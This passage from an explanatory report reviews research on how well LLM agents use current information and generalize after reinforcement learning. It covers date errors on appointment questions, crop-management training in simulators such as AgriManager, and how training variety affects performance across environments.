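An agent can fetch the right information, accept it in its reasoning and still give advice that ignores it. Su and colleagues found this in conversations about appointments. In one example, a user books a health check for 6 May, and the agent's notes include instructions to fast beforehand. The user returns on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. The conversation doesn't show whether the user went to the appointment, but it is too late to prepare for it.

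The team collected 940 responses from five models, changing the date and how the agent learned it while keeping the earlier conversation the same. In one comparison of 40 matched pairs, all 40 responses dated the day before the appointment correctly treated it as upcoming. Of the 40 dated thirty days after the appointment, 17 still treated it as upcoming, although the agent had checked the clock each time.

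The models' final answers sometimes contradicted their own reasoning about the date. Su and colleagues examined 346 responses from after the appointment, all from models that show their reasoning. The reasoning noted that the date had passed in 342 responses, but in 116 of those 342, the final answer still treated the appointment as upcoming.

Nearly all of these errors came from two models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the error in 58 of 87 responses and Qwen3.5-397B in 53 of 88, compared with 5 of 87 for hy3 and none of 84 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. An agent that failed at this step as often as DeepSeek-V4-Flash would complete the whole chain only about a third of the time, even if the other five steps never failed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's result shows that current models can avoid the error.

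Giving the agent more explicit information about the date reduced its errors. The table compares its responses to the same appointments after the date had passed, first with only the clock tool and then with extra information.

| Extra information | Pairs compared | Treated as upcoming, clock tool only | Treated as upcoming, with the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current date in the user's message | 118 | 71 (60%) | 28 (24%) |
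| A clock reading already fetched | 124 | 73 (59%) | 32 (26%) |
| Both dates and a statement that the appointment had passed | 123 | 73 (59%) | 0 |

A statement supplied with the question may influence the answer more than a conclusion the model reaches in its own reasoning. This explanation is more likely than Su and colleagues' conclusion that the main difficulty is working out how the two dates relate. The models had already worked that out in nearly all of the reasoning the researchers examined, and four of the five models got at least 69 of 70 simple date questions right.

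The same approach might help with farm data. A weather tool could return "half the usual rain for these weeks" along with the total in millimetres, and a calendar tool could return that the planting period had ended. But Su and colleagues tested the approach only on appointments, in artificial Chinese conversations that always ended with the same question. Another language model scored the answers, and they didn't test models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

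Stating that the date had passed may also have encouraged the agent to assume that the user had gone to the appointment, although it had no record of this. In 102 of 189 such responses, the agent used words associated with a completed appointment. The count includes cautious mentions, so not all of these were mistakes. Similarly, an agent told that the planting period had ended might assume that the farmer had planted.

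## Can training on more varied conditions reduce the loss?

An agent benefits from live data only if it can use them. Developers can train this skill by having the agent practise under many different conditions, so that an unfamiliar field or year is more like those it has already handled. The most detailed test in farming is AgriManager, for which Gui and colleagues trained a small language model by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned higher rewards.

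### One season in a simulator

The team used a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights and three established crop simulators, WOFOST, DSSAT and Cycles. A potato season in WOFOST works as follows:

1. The model reads a text description of the field, which gives the crop's growth stage, the nutrients and moisture in the soil, the inputs applied so far and the day's weather.
2. It reasons briefly and chooses one action. It can do nothing, irrigate, or apply nitrogen, phosphorus or potassium, with four amounts to choose from in each case.
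3. The simulator advances ten days and returns a new description.
4. At the end of the season, the reward is the harvest minus the cost of the inputs, which the simulation converts into kilograms of crop.

In one published example, the soil had almost no available potassium on day 140, and the model applied 40 kg per hectare. This cost the equivalent of 90 kg of crop, so it was worthwhile if the harvest rose by more than that. The choice was sensible, but in its reasoning the model mistakenly described 27 kg of tubers per hectare as high, when a successful harvest is thousands of kilograms.

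The model attempted each training season four times, and the training method made the choices from the better attempts more likely. For comparison, the team trained a conventional neural network, which reads numbers instead of text, on the same number of simulated seasons. They also trained a version of the language model that answered without reasoning first. In the WOFOST tests of new weather and crops, that version mostly learned to do nothing, so the results below are for the reasoning version unless stated otherwise.

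### New weather, crops and prices

The weather test trained the model on ordinary seasons and then evaluated it on four other kinds. The table shows average profit in tonnes of crop per hectare. The last two columns are for the neural network, with either one or eight weight updates per batch of experience.

| Crop and weather | Untrained model | Trained model | Network, one update | Network, eight updates |
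|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potatoes, ordinary | 6.18 | 8.55 | 5.99 | 9.35 |
| Potatoes, drought | 4.54 | 6.83 | 3.29 | 7.79 |
| Potatoes, wet | 7.93 | 9.62 | 7.42 | 10.32 |
| Potatoes, hot | 9.02 | 10.77 | 7.69 | 10.51 |
| Potatoes, cold | 6.07 | 7.86 | 5.28 | 8.37 |
| Chickpeas, ordinary | −0.08 | 2.06 | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| Chickpeas, drought | −0.11 | 1.85 | 0.54 | 2.85 |
| Chickpeas, wet | −0.36 | 1.57 | 0.17 | 2.16 |
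| Chickpeas, hot | −0.28 | 1.49 | 0.32 | 2.01 |
| Chickpeas, cold | −0.51 | 0.74 | −0.80 | 1.02 |

The trained language model beat the one-update network in every row, by 1.16 to 3.54 tonnes. But the eight-update network, which the team ran only once on this test, beat the language model in nine of the ten rows. So the results don't show that language models handle unusual weather better than conventional networks.

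Training raised profits but didn't reduce the absolute loss from drought. The untrained model's potato profit was 1.64 tonnes lower in a drought than in ordinary weather, and the trained model's was 1.72 tonnes lower. The relative drop shrank from 27% to 20% because the trained model had a higher profit in ordinary weather.

The crops were simulated, but the weather came from records of real seasons. The team used "drought" loosely, to mean the driest third of the test seasons that remained after it had set aside the coldest and hottest.

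The crop test is more informative about variety, because the team changed the number of crops in training while keeping the total at 1,600 seasons. They then tested the model on barley, groundnuts, pigeon peas and seed onions, none of which it had trained on. The prompt described each crop's traits, such as its preferred temperatures. Profit on these new crops averaged 1.63 tonnes after training on four crops, 1.73 after eight and 1.83 after sixteen, compared with 0.89 for the untrained model. Training on four crops gave nearly four-fifths of the improvement that sixteen did, and the differences among the three training sets are small enough to be chance variation between training runs. In a third of the seasons with new crops, the trained model did worse than an agent that did nothing.

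In the price test, the model chose between maize and soybeans each year for 19 years. It was trained on prices that favoured neither crop strongly, then tested on similar prices and on high maize and high soybean prices. Its revenue averaged $29,826, compared with $28,369 for the neural network. The untrained model earned $13,752 with reasoning and $20,451 without. Much of the improvement over the untrained model did not require learning, because a fixed rule of alternating the two crops, starting with the more expensive one, earned $28,555.

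### Missing readings and other simulators

Gui and colleagues also tested changes to the interface. They used a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and following a simple set of rules from farming guides scores 1. On maize, with all readings available, the trained model scored 5.4 and the untrained model scored 3.1. Without the readings of soil nutrients and moisture, the trained model fell to 0.9, below the untrained model's 1.4. Removing the weather readings made almost no difference, presumably because soil moisture already reflected recent rain.

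Training therefore didn't make up for missing information about the field's condition. But the model always had the soil readings during training, so a model trained without them might do better.

The next table gives the model's profits, in tonnes per hectare, when it trained in one simulator and managed maize in another. The figures are comparable only within a column.

| Trained in | Tested in WOFOST | Tested in DSSAT | Tested in Cycles |
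|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.03 | 1.07 | 10.71 |
| WOFOST | 6.41 | 3.91 | 10.11 |
| DSSAT | 4.60 | 6.97 | 9.87 |
| Cycles | 4.21 | 3.05 | 11.35 |

In four of the six moves to another simulator, the trained model did worse than the untrained one. It did better in the two moves into DSSAT, but part of that gain came from learning how to format an answer. The untrained model never gave a DSSAT answer in the required format, so it scored the same as doing nothing.

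Training in all three simulators at once worked better for DSSAT. The jointly trained model recovered about 86% of a specialist's improvement on DSSAT profit, but averaged slightly below the untrained model on the other two profit tests. The joint training included DSSAT with a different goal, maximising yield instead of profit, so the 86% doesn't measure performance in an unseen simulator.

### A different place and year

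In AgriManager, Cycles comes closest to testing performance in later years. The model trained on weather from 1980 to 1995 at one site, then managed maize at the same site in weather from 2004 to 2016. Training raised its profit in the later years from 10.71 to 11.35 tonnes. The team doesn't report a matching score for the earlier years, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost because of the change of period.

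In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026) trained a neural network to grow wheat in WOFOST using a single season, the weather of 2000 at a site in South Dakota. When they moved it to a site in southern Belgium, with the weather of 1984 and a different soil, its yield fell from 5,976 to 110 kg per hectare. An agent built on GPT-5.6 Luna, with no farming practice, went from 4,152 to 6,519 kg after the same move, so the Belgian site could support a good crop.

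The network that collapsed after the move to Belgium had trained on the same season about 4,000 times. Gui and colleagues' potato networks trained on 1,600 different seasons and kept more than half of their usual profit in every kind of weather. The variety may have prevented a similar collapse, but the move to Belgium was also a larger change than a dry or cold season.

### When practice in one setting damages another

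Research on agents outside farming also finds that training in one setting can lower performance in others. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 in five text-based settings, including online shopping, household chores and a simple grid world called BabyAI. The larger model gained an average of 41 points in the setting it trained in, but only 3.4 in the others.

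After training in BabyAI, the larger model's shopping score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the model learning to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. That can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model's shopping score rose from 15.30 to 28.36 after the same training.

The larger model was later trained in a second setting, covering all 20 ordered pairs of settings. Averaging the published scores gives a gain of 3.8 points in the three settings not used in training, hardly more than after training in one setting. But training on the target task itself worked very well. After the model damaged by training in BabyAI was also trained in shopping, its shopping score rose to 83.60.

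Adding irrelevant details to training tasks is an easy way to vary them, and it can reduce some of the loss. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model on a box-pushing puzzle, and its success rate on a shopping task fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. When they added irrelevant details to the puzzle descriptions during training, the rate fell only to 24.8%. They suggest that these details teach a model to pick out what matters. In farming, the equivalent might be to add unneeded sensor readings, but these would not teach the model anything about Brazil.

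### Which kind of variety helps

Variety helps most when it adds whole new settings. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured how an agent's loss L, calculated from its success rate, fell as they increased the number D of different training examples:

L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

K is a constant, L∞ is the part of the loss that more examples can't remove, and a larger α means the loss falls faster as examples are added. For new worlds, such as an unfamiliar app or software project, α was 0.44, so doubling the number of worlds removed 26% of the reducible loss. For new content within the same world, such as another bug in the same project, α was 0.07, so doubling the amount of content removed only 5%.

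By analogy, an agent might learn less from another season on the same farm than from one on a farm with different soil, crops and rules. This is only a reasonable guess, because He and colleagues didn't test farming.

Training in more environments can help, but it doesn't always. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four kinds of tool-use task rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments grew from 0 to 1,978, with smaller gains after 500. But in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), agents that work from images sometimes did worse when the same total amount of training was spread over more environments. Training on a selection of 30 environments could give better results than training on all 200. Training one model on a mix of environments lowered scores by 10.7% compared with training a separate model for each, but by only 1.3% when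 the same tasks were in text. Adding environments may therefore be less risky for an agent that reads weather records than for one that looks at satellite images.

### When variety can replace fresh data

AgriManager doesn't show that varied training can replace live data, because the agent received current readings before every decision and the study included no text-only model. The potato prompt also gave the day of the season and the crop's growth stage, so the model didn't need to recall a crop calendar.

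Training on more varied conditions could remove the need to look up facts that stay the same from year to year. If a model were fine-tuned on farms in both Iowa and Mato Grosso, the place name would help predict the harvest month, so the model could learn to give the right month without checking a calendar. Training on farms in many other countries instead of Mato Grosso would help less, since it might teach the model to adjust for the hemisphere but not when farmers in Mato Grosso plant.

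No amount of past variety can tell a model whether this year was dry. In the earlier invented region, the standard deviation σ of yields was 0.4 tonnes. If a model has seen n independent past harvests and predicts their average, its typical error is

σ√(1 + 1/n)

The error is 0.57 tonnes after one year, 0.44 after five and 0.41 after thirty, and it never falls below 0.40. The good rainfall record in that example reduced the error to 0.24, but a model can use the record only if it captures how rainfall relates to yield.

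A model trained only on years with similar rainfall can't learn how much a dry year matters, so the training data must include years with varied rainfall. The data must also identify conditions that change the effect of a dry year, such as irrigation. Otherwise, a model trained on both irrigated and rain-fed farms would learn an average effect, which would be wrong for both in a drought.
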